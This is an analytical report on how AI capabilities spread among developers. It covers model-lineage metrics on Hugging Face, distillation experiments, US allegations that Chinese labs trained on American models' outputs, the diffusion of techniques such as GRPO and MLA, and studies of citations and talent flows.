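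virality = Σ d(i, j) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of models in the family, d(i, j) is the number of links between models i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. If nine people each alter the same original, which is a pure broadcast, nine pairs of models are one link apart and the other 36 are two links apart, so the score is 1.8. If the same ten models form a single chain, the score is 3.7. With 100 models, the broadcast scores 1.98, still below the limit of 2 that it never reaches at any size, and the chain scores 33.7.

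Across 1.86 million models, virality was quite low in many families, whose models mostly descended directly from one original, but some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. Measuring virality requires a tree, in which each model has only one parent, so Laufer and colleagues kept only the first-listed parent of each merged model and may have missed some lines of descent through merges.

Their data contain 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. The parent was itself fine-tuned from another model in only 40,922 of these cases, so about 79% of fine-tuned models come straight from an original. Only about 6% are three or more generations removed from one. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 direct derivatives, only two of which have derivatives of their own.

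Even the longer chains of derivatives may involve fewer developers than they seem to. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is one generation below Qwen2.5-7B, but Alibaba made both. Counting only a developer's direct derivatives therefore misses little here.

Developers also lose some control over the terms on which others use their work. In 15% of cases, a derivative has a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms. Derivatives that drop this licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that some of these changes break the original agreement.

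### The Model Disruption Index

Some derivatives might still become more important than their parents. To find them, Wei and colleagues adapted a measure from the study of scientific papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. The Model Disruption Index (MDI) applies the same idea to models released within 90 days after a given model:

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z + ε)

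X is the number of new models that build on the given model but not on its parent, Z is the number that build on the parent but not on the given model, and Y is the number that build on both. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If three new models build only on the given model, two only on the parent and one on both, the index is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.167. A score of 1 means all developers have moved to the given model, and −1 means all have stayed with its parent.

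The average score over 29,286 models was −0.53, with the largest cluster near −1. Wei and colleagues conclude that most models reinforce an existing line of development and few redirect it. Scores tended to be positive only for models with more than about 149 direct derivatives.

This agrees with the broadcast pattern, but derivatives of popular models are also likely to score low because the index compares each model with its own parent. That makes it a poor measure of how much others use a model. If 50 people build on a fine-tuned version of Qwen within 90 days while 450 build on the original, the fine-tuned version scores −0.8, even though very few models attract 50 derivatives. A version of an obscure model scores 1 if it attracts two derivatives and its parent attracts none.

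Scores near zero are also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues interpret them as developers splitting between the new model and its parent. But the index is also zero when nobody builds on either within 90 days, and the sample includes models whose first derivatives appeared after that. Longer observation windows reduced the cluster near zero, as one would expect if some of these models had no derivatives yet at 90 days.

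The analogy with papers is also loose. A scientist normally cites both a recent paper and the older work it builds on, but someone who fine-tunes a model usually lists only one parent model, so few models other than merges can count towards Y.

The index's most serious limitation for studying who drives the spread is that it excludes all base models, because they have no parent to be compared with. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gets no score, however many people build on it. The index can identify an unusually successful fine-tuned model, but it cannot rank the developers or countries whose models others build on most.

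### Undeclared parents

The lineage network relies on uploaders to name their base models, but doing so is optional and nobody checks what they enter (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*). A company that would rather not mention a Chinese base model can leave the tag out. Closed derivatives don't appear at all, so Hugging Face has no record that Cursor built Composer 2 partly on Kimi K2.5.

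The network misses some real influence even when everyone reports honestly. Wei and colleagues note that successive versions from one developer, such as Qwen2 and Qwen3, usually aren't linked. Distillation can also hide a developer's influence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has 24.7 million downloads, started from Qwen's weights but learned to reason from R1's outputs. Crediting its downloads to the original base model assigns them all to Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

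Researchers have begun to infer parentage from the models themselves. One method, MoTHer, can recover a family tree with the direction of descent, but it needs the models' weights. Two others, Model Provenance Testing and PhyloLM, need only a model's outputs, but they can't tell parent from child. A later method, Ogawa and colleagues' TRACE-Edge, recovers the direction without the weights, but it needs the probabilities that each model gives to a set of known answers. Some paid services provide these probabilities.

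The method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model give higher probabilities to the answers in its training data, and that its descendants inherit much of the increase. For each training task, such as maths or medicine, it calculates:

δ(f → m) = average of [S(m) − S(f)]

S is the log-probability per token that a model gives to a correct answer, averaged over many example questions from the task. A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model R on maths to make model A, and someone else fine-tunes A on medicine to make B. δ from A to B is high for medicine and near zero for maths. δ from R to B is high for both, which suggests a step is missing. δ from B to A is negative for medicine, so the direction must be wrong. A is therefore the most likely parent of B. TRACE-Edge scores every possible pair this way and chooses the tree with the highest total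 score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees they had built from three base models and seven tasks. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they used the actual training examples as questions. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

These conditions were much easier than those on Hugging Face. The method needs a list of all the training tasks, assumes that no model in the tree is missing, and cannot handle merges. It could help check a suspicion about a particular model, but it is far from able to fill the gaps in a network of 2.5 million models. For now, Qwen's share of declared derivatives is a good estimate of its share of all derivatives only if people who build on Qwen are about as likely to declare it as people who build on other models are to declare theirs.

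### The main relays and whether they are originators

Alibaba is the largest relay by total downloads and by derivatives, mainly because it publishes good models small enough for most people to run. DeepSeek is the main relay among the largest open models, which are closest to the frontier. Meta held Alibaba's position in 2024 and still had the second-highest total in March 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai have far fewer downloads, but their large models do well for their size. In the summer of 2026, they released the most capable Chinese models. OpenAI and Nvidia have become important relays with only a few models each.

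Few of these developers also originate frontier capabilities, since neither Meta nor any Chinese developer had held the ECI record among reasoning models by September 2026. OpenAI and Google are both originators and relays, but with different models. DeepSeek is the best example of a relay that also originated something important, though its innovations were mostly cheaper methods.

The records are less useful for judging what would have happened without a particular developer's models. People evidently switch easily, since the most popular base for new derivatives changed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen in little more than a year, and Hugging Face estimates that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. Close substitutes also exist at the most popular sizes. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 152 million downloads and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct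 has 134 million. If Alibaba had published nothing, most of the people who built on Qwen would probably have used another model, with a modest loss of quality.

The loss would have been larger if all the Chinese developers had kept their weights closed. In the Stanford analysis, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best open American model on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Without them, anyone who needed downloadable weights in 2025 would have had to use a noticeably weaker model. So Chinese developers have had more counterfactual influence on open models as a group than any one has had alone.

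## Training on a rival's outputs: experiments and allegations

Hugging Face's records contain little about closed models, but the developers of those models may still spread capabilities by selling answers that competitors can use for distillation. Experiments show how much a model can learn this way. It is harder to find out which developers have distilled one another's models, because most of the evidence comes from companies and governments accusing a rival.

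### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. A developer starts with a student that already has a general training, often an open-weight model. It sends the teacher a large set of questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It discards the bad ones, for example by checking the maths or running the code. Then it trains the student to predict each saved answer one token at a time. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces this quantity:

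loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's t-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22.

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described an earlier form of distillation that gives the student model more information than text alone. Suppose the teacher model is completing a sentence about Australia's capital and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. A saved answer contains only the word "Canberra", but Hinton's method trains the student to reproduce both percentages. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paid services don't return the information this method requires, so outsiders have to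 train on text.

A developer that distills a rival's model gets only the abilities its prompts bring out, and it needs its own student model and the chips to train it. Someone who copies the model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities they never thought to ask about.

Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1, makes a student model more likely to repeat what worked in its own attempts. A teacher's answers can't replace those attempts, but they can raise the student's success rate beforehand. Under DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, the student learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts fail, because they all get the same reward. A student that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If distillation first raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. A teacher can also write the problems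 or grade the attempts, so a developer can use a competitor's model in reinforcement learning without imitating its answers.

### What students learn in experiments

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on R1's outputs, so the effect of the student model's size is easy to see. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition math problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

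| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's AIME score with about a twentieth as many parameters, although R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's MATH score but only 36% of its AIME score, so a developer who tested it only on MATH would conclude that nearly everything had transferred. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, the smallest student scored just 9 points above guessing.

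A better training recipe may not help a student model that is too small. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the results of a teacher that made several model calls on each problem. The student stayed below the teacher even when the researchers changed the mix of data, trained for longer and let training alter more of the student's parameters. A 4-billion-parameter student surpassed the teacher. Extra calls almost always improved the teacher, but the smaller student showed no clear trend.

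The benefit also depends on what the student model can already do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that could hardly answer school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) in the required format.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
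| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions accounted for almost all of the gain on GSM8K. On MATH, most of the gain came from the final answers, and the frontier models' reasoning added only about 1 to 5 points. A starting score below 1% also suggests that the student model was partly learning how to set out an answer, which is much easier to teach than maths.

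*DistillGuard* (2026) used a more capable student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found almost no benefit. After the student trained on outputs from the larger Qwen3-14B, its score fell from 68.4% to 67.8% on 500 MATH problems and from 94.5% to 91.5% on a coding test, but rose slightly on a conversation test. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, the maths score fell to 31.4%, presumably because the student learned to skip steps it used to work through. DeepSeek and Moonshot also start with capable students, so this result may be a better guide to their gains than the jump on GSM8K. But they can train on outputs from models much stronger than Qwen3-14B, so they may benefit more.

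A teacher model can pass some of its skill to a student model without any training. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, compared how a teacher and a student approached the same tasks, then wrote the differences up as a guide for the student. On spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, the guide closed 75% to 95% of the gap between the two models. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve problems and write notes on its procedure. With these notes, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.730 to 0.800 on four reasoning tasks.

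These tasks are narrow, and a guide to spreadsheets won't help with much else. But such a guide probably takes far fewer requests to produce than a training set, and anyone can copy it, so the number of requests a developer makes is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Request counts are nevertheless most of what providers have published. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs in breach of its terms. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a June letter to two US senators. Lambert guesses that each exchange might have contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column of the table applies his guess to all four companies.

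| Developer | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

Alibaba's exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 a day. For comparison, Lambert says the Olmo 3 team trained its model on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. If the figures are even roughly right, MiniMax and Alibaba had more than enough material for a serious training effort.

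Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect its next model noticeably. This isn't obvious, because Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the top of the table's range for DeepSeek is close to that. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek wanted grades for its own model's answers and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions, as well as reasoning. Grades and short replies use few tokens, so the real total was probably well below the table's range. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on agents that use tools, which were Claude's particular strengths.

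Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it detected MiniMax's activity before the company had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new version of Claude within a day of its launch. These claims are detailed enough to be credible, but only Anthropic can see the logs. Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret them, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions.

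When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI also accused it of training on the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

### What the US government alleges

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memorandum that companies, mainly Chinese ones, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He added that the resulting models were similar to the originals and sold for less, but could not match their full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 22 July he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses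 Moonshot AI* (2026).

The most detailed accusations came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. It alleges that six Chinese developers have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists what each developer allegedly learned and from whom.

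| Developer | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4, several Claude and Gemini models | V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and other Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent work by Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude models and GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent work by Step 4 |
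| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. This is a stronger claim than the April memorandum makes, although a company could rely heavily on distillation and still end up with a weaker model. The advisory also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that Beijing directed them.

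Release dates cast doubt on part of the case against DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Of the teacher models on the advisory's list, only the GPT-4 variants were available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. These later models may have contributed to updated versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, but not to the original V3 and R1, which made the company famous. The advisory also objects that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. That objection applies to V3's original training only if GPT-4 outputs or other early data made a large contribution, and the later models on the list are not evidence that they did.

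The claim about Kimi K3 fits the dates better, but the dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Fable 5 was released in June, as Axios reported, 37 days before K3, and was offline for part of that time after the US restrictions of 12 June. Five weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but long enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stage of training. Moonshot could have used older models earlier in training. CyberScoop reports that the advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

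### How China and the companies replied

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations over K3 on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying they "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Washington was ignoring how soon Chinese models follow American ones. A short interval is evidence against a follower having copied the very latest model, but much weaker evidence against its having learned from that model's predecessors.

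After the September advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not immediately responded to Anthropic's accusation in June.

Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

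### What Chinese documents record

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The papers are better evidence than the allegations in one respect, because the researchers describe their own work and often name both the teacher and student models.

- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. After translation, these gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
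- Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- Researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan reported in February 2026 that GPT-4o had written plans for teams of programming agents, which they used to train a smaller model to organise such teams.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was economically attractive because a developer can pay once for an expensive answer and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Government policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but the policy documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

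This is good evidence that Chinese researchers regard training on the outputs of American models as ordinary practice. It doesn't show how common the practice is, because Reuters was looking for examples of it. The papers also mostly describe teaching particular skills using models that were no longer at the frontier by 2026, so they explain little about how Moonshot built K3.

### American developers that learn from Chinese models

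The ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models has some support. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to a series of launches in which American developers built on Chinese open models. One is Cursor's Composer 2, though Cursor started from Kimi's weights rather than just training on its answers.

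Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can generate as many outputs as their chips allow. They can also see the probability of every possible token, so they can use Hinton's fuller form of distillation. DeepSeek's MIT licence permits this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The American and Chinese cases therefore differ in whether the developer had permission, even where the training method was the same.

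If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Cursor gained from Kimi may have originally come from Claude. Moonshot would then have passed part of a closed American model's ability to a third developer through Kimi, which Cursor could use openly. But Moonshot's and Cursor's own training may account for all of Composer 2's skills.

The flow from China to America seems to have spread frontier capabilities less, because the strongest American developers are ahead of their Chinese competitors and have less to learn from them.

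### Contact is not capability

The number of exchanges does not seem to measure how much a developer learned, since the developers with the most did not catch up fastest. By February 2026, Anthropic had detected nearly four times as many exchanges by MiniMax as by Moonshot. But Moonshot matched the ECI score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in July, and MiniMax still hadn't by the end of August. DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges, matched it in August, within about two weeks of Alibaba, which had the most.

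Four companies are too few to show that distillation doesn't work, particularly as they differ in skill and computing power. The counts also cover only the exchanges that one provider detected, and Lambert notes that outsiders don't know how much these developers used other American models. But the comparison does show that a developer's rank by exchanges poorly predicts its rank by capability.

Claude is the most prominent teacher model in the public record partly because Anthropic published its counts, which is another source of bias. In the Chinese papers that Reuters describes, all the teachers are OpenAI models.

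Lambert adds that training on another model's answers doesn't automatically improve a model. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, as happened on two of the three tests in *DistillGuard*. Much of a follower's gain therefore depends on its own skill in choosing and combining data.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI asks whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a leading developer's computing power. It concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities, and describes the evidence as patchy.

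Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so this suggests that Olmo 3 needed about a sixth of the computation. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation, because distillation was only one part of the method.

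That figure leaves out the work of producing the data. Lambert says his team used millions of processor hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate text for Olmo 3. A follower that buys a closed model's outputs doesn't need its own hardware for this step, because the text is generated on the provider's chips. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for anyone who can pay for requests but not for a large cluster.

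Epoch AI also considers the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A competitor would probably not get as close as this result suggests, because OpenAI has the teacher model's weights and full probabilities. The mini models also do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual knowledge.

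If distillation saves a follower a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold, which still leaves the leader well ahead. Other improvements could reduce it further. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the company reported that new designs and training recipes had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Together, the two savings would cancel the tenfold disadvantage only if the leaders had made no similar improvements. They almost certainly had, and they can also use whatever Moonshot publishes.

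Lambert also notes that Chinese developers can use a larger share of their computing power for training because they have had fewer customers to serve. If a leader had 100 units and used half to serve customers, while a follower had 10 and used two, the leader would have about six times as much left for research and training. A fourfold saving in computing power would make up most of that difference. Epoch AI's conclusion is reasonable for the gap it assumes, but the relevant gap may be smaller than tenfold for some developers, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips.

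### What followers would do without American outputs

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert wrote that if distillation from closed American models contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree".

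The timing of the lag gives the official's claim little support. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, even though Anthropic says the distillation campaigns were growing. Meta, xAI and Google also reached the level of GPT-5.2 Pro within four weeks of Moonshot, and the advisory accuses none of them of distillation. But this is weak evidence that distillation didn't matter, because the Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without it, and the American companies had much more computing power to help them keep up.

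Lambert's confidence about K3 rests mostly on how good the model is. A strong result shows that Moonshot is skilled, but a skilled developer could also make good use of a rival model's outputs. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as "somewhat distilled" and says it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. According to the essay, K3's later training is closer to the frontier than its base model. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could Moonshot's own reinforcement learning or training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

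The best argument that followers could manage without American outputs comes from reinforcement learning. A student model has to generate its own attempts, and Lambert points out that this takes most of the computing power in that kind of training. A follower also needs varied practice tasks and graders that the model can't fool, which saved answers don't provide. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions to imitate at that stage, so a teacher model is not strictly necessary. If a student hardly ever succeeds at first, its developer can generate many attempts and train on the few correct ones. This uses more chips, which most Chinese developers are short of.

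They could also pay experts to write worked solutions, which American developers buy from companies that hire specialists in subjects such as maths, medicine and finance. China has plenty of experts too. After Moonshot AI released K3, Lambert wrote that he was hearing more about a data industry there, although it was far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets. Experts cost much more than a model's answers and take longer to organise. The difference probably matters most for long agent tasks, where one demonstration may take a person hours and automatic checking is harder than in maths.

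Followers can also switch teacher models. Lambert thought in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was uniquely good for teaching agent skills, but expected its advantage to fade within months as other models improved. Losing access to Claude alone would therefore probably mean somewhat lower quality and a delay of a few months at most for a follower. Losing every closed American model would set the follower back further, but it could still train on the outputs of Kimi K3, which it can download and run without permission from anyone in America.

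## Papers and careers: tracing methods and know-how

Developers rarely admit to training on a competitor's outputs. They are more open about the published methods they use, and their researchers often list past employers on public profiles. Analysts can use these records to trace a technique from its first paper to a rival's model, or a researcher from one laboratory to the next.

### How long four techniques took to reach rivals

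Google researchers introduced the Transformer in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Almost all current language models use this design. It is built around attention, a mechanism that AlphaFold 2 also used.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so a developer can add parameters without a matching rise in computation. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek's abstract, reprinted in Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025).

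DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with the same model. A language model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. MLA compresses these numbers, which helped DeepSeek cut the memory they use by 93.3% compared with its earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

GRPO, which DeepSeek later used for R1, compares a model's answers with one another. The previous standard method trained a second network to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO uses less compute because it doesn't need that network.

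| Technique | First paper | Early use by a rival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Mixture of experts in large language models | Google, January 2017 | Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 83 months |
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |

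The long interval for mixture-of-experts models depends on what counts as adoption. Meta and Alibaba built experimental ones in 2021, and press reports in 2023 said that GPT-4 was one, which OpenAI never confirmed. Mixtral was the first that many outsiders could download and use. Still, the technique spread slowly for a published method. All the experts have to fit in memory even though most are idle at any moment, and early versions were hard to train, so the technique suited developers with large clusters and experienced engineers. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Meta and OpenAI had all released open-weight models that used it.

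GRPO spread faster. Alibaba was using it four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1's fame can't explain that adoption, though it probably explains some later ones, such as Nvidia's use of GRPO for its Nemotron models in 2025.

Rivals could also manage without DeepSeek's two techniques, GRPO and MLA. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5, its answer to o1, with a different algorithm. Alibaba's Qwen3 models used an older Google method for saving memory instead of MLA, and in July 2025 Alibaba published its own replacement for GRPO. If DeepSeek had kept either technique secret, its competitors would still have built their models, but they would probably have paid somewhat more to train or run them. By contrast, none of the leading developers has abandoned the Transformer, though several now combine it with cheaper designs, so Google's paper probably had much more counterfactual influence than either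 of DeepSeek's. How much more depends on how soon somebody else would have found something similar, as researchers had been using attention in translation systems since 2014.

### What citations can prove

A citation shows that the authors knew about an earlier work by the time they finished their own, but not that they used it. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 is better evidence of use, because it describes the model's design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and lists the changes, including more experts and fewer attention heads. Anyone can check this in the weights Moonshot published, because MLA changes their shape. GRPO doesn't, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of whether it was used.

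Citation counts are more useful for showing who pays attention to whom. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that in every subfield of AI, Chinese AI patents had much stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents did, and weaker links to American patents outside AI. Chinese AI inventors evidently work on problems close to those of American AI inventors. But the paper's comparison covers only Chinese citations of American patents, so it can't show whether Americans pay as much attention to Chinese work. Patent examiners also add citations, including some to patents the inventor had never seen.

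Chinese AI papers have had more citations on average than American ones since around 2019, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The researchers warn that this doesn't prove higher quality, because the size and habits of a country's research community also affect the count. Suppose every new paper cites ten of the previous year's papers from its own country. If the country's output stays the same, each paper gets ten citations on average. If output doubles the next year, each of the earlier papers gets an average of 20, with no change in quality. China's output has grown quickly, so some of its lead probably comes from this effect.

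The same researchers found that changes in the American share of publications help predict later changes in China's. This is consistent with China following the United States, but it would also happen if both countries responded to the same opportunities and the United States responded sooner.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies also have more citation impact, but are more insular and favour recent work. A group whose members mostly cite one another's latest papers will look influential in citation counts even if few outsiders use its methods.

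Citations can also credit whoever passed on an idea instead of whoever originated it. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) studied papers outside computer science that cite AI research. Later authors were more likely to cite such a paper instead of its AI sources when it came from a leading AI institution. Something similar probably happens among AI developers. An engineer who learns about mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek's reports has little reason to cite Google's 2017 paper, and a count of recent citations would then rank DeepSeek first.

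An idea can be hard to assign to one country even when its source is clear. Kaiming He and three colleagues wrote the 2015 paper on residual networks, or ResNet, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. The paper introduced shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable, and nearly all generative models now use them. By *Nature*'s count it is the most cited paper of this century, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article. ResNet would count as Chinese in a ranking by location and as American in a ranking by the employer's headquarters. Kaiming He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and also works for Google DeepMind.

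### What the leading laboratories no longer publish

Citation studies can trace only published methods. OpenAI published GPT-3's design, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. That is about how far open models lag behind closed ones, so even a temporary embargo could keep a method out of a rival's next model.

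These companies still publish a good deal about safety tests and often name their staff. OpenAI's o1 safety report lists 265 authors, by Zegart and Johnston's count, so outsiders know more about who built o1 than about how they did it.

Conference records may also show the effects of secrecy. In 2022 Google employed more of the researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, than any other institution. By 2025 Peking University was first, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. Google may have published less, or Chinese universities may have grown faster. Either way, researchers who stop publishing after joining OpenAI or Anthropic disappear from such data just as they start frontier work.

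### Which firms AI workers move to

Secrecy makes careers more important as evidence, because people who change jobs take with them what papers leave out. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of such moves. The group, which included researchers at MIT and Peking University, started from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms and drew a link from one listed company to another whenever someone left an AI job at the first for one at the second. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022.

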